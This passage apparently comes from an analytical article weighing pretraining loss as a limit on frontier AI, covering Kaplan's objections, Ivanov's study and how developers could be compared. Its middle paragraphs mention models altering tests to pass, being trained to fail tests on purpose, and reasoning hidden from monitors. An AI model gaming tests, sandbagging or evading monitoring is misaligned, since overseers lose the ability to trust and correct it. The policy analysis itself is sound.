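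One of three drawbacks Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model. Ivanov's rough estimate of the problem is that a fixed limit on loss would, at best, slow progress to about half its current pace if the results for open-weight models carried over to the leading companies.

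That estimate may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Ivanov measured progress at fixed loss while developers were also free to work on pretraining. Under a limit on pretraining, they would move people and hardware to post-training, which could speed it up. They might also run out of ways to improve a fixed base model. Ivanov adds that half the current pace could still be worth having, and might even be the right pace.

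Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's measured loss without weakening it, by changing how they organise its training or the format of the evaluation. One simple way would be to reserve 5% of the model's probability for a token that never occurs. This would shrink the probabilities of all other tokens by 5% and raise the loss by 0.051 nats per token, almost twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The ranking of real continuations would not change, and removing the extra token would restore the original loss.

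An inspector would notice that, but it would be harder to object to a developer who measured the loss just before the final stage of pretraining, in which a falling learning rate lowers the loss, or who moved some of the training text into a stage it called post-training. Limits on capability scores have a similar weakness, since a developer can train a model to fail a test on purpose. In both cases, someone outside the company would have to examine the model and its training as well as the published number.

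The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining could push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour, because a model learns whatever earns the reward. If a programming task checks only that the tests pass, a model may learn to alter the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

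draganover's evidence points the other way. If a lower loss lets a model do more work without writing down its reasoning, then it also leaves less for a monitor to read. An architecture can have the same effect. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes each token through the same layers several times and so does more of its work out of sight. A limit on loss would hold back hidden reasoning in particular, and a developer who turned to reinforcement learning instead would get much of the benefit through longer written reasoning, which people can at least inspect.

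The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a model that has learned bad habits from faulty rewards is more dangerous than one whose thinking nobody can follow. The published losses can't settle that, but the case of GPT-4.5 and o3 is enough to show that a limit based on loss alone would not work as a limit on capability.

Pachocki's proposal includes "other measurements", so it is not such a limit. Kaplan wants three measurements in addition to loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also thinks these measurements could be useful in a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for some time after training a new model before using frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger ones.

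These measurements become outdated as agents improve, a problem that loss was meant to avoid. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need, now doubles about every 3.6 months. They also warn that such abilities are getting harder to measure. At that rate, agents that can complete ten-hour tasks when a test is built would be able to complete hundred-hour tasks about a year later. Researchers therefore have to keep building tests with longer tasks, while the held-out code can be reused until it leaks or models approach the lowest possible loss on it.

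### What a comparison between developers would require

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so nobody can tell from the two charts which company has the better base model. Kaplan says only the slopes are comparable.

Even the slopes are hard to compare between companies, because losses on two kinds of text usually rise and fall together but by different amounts. If a fall of 0.10 on OpenAI's code corresponded to a fall of 0.05 on Anthropic's, two companies that were improving equally fast would publish slopes that differed by a factor of two. Comparing each company with its own past is safer, as METR did when it divided OpenAI's recent rate by its earlier one.

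A direct comparison would need a shared corpus that neither company had trained on, preferably new text on several subjects, with the loss on each subject published separately. The companies would have to report bits per byte and give their models the same amount of preceding text. They would also have to agree on where pretraining ends.

Ivanov's study shows that much of this is feasible. It used nine datasets, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for the models' different tokenisers. The models ranked similarly on the three mixtures of datasets, but less consistently on single datasets. Ivanov could download the models, but for a closed model, the company would have to run the test itself or let an outsider see the probabilities of an unreleased base model, one of its most closely guarded assets. Pachocki says that publishing even OpenAI's 13 losses took some thought,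 because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Comparing capability would also require results for the finished models at several fixed limits on output length, including one that allows little or no reasoning. Together with the losses, these results would probably show that GPT-4o and o1 come from very similar base models and that o1 has learned to use thousands of extra tokens.
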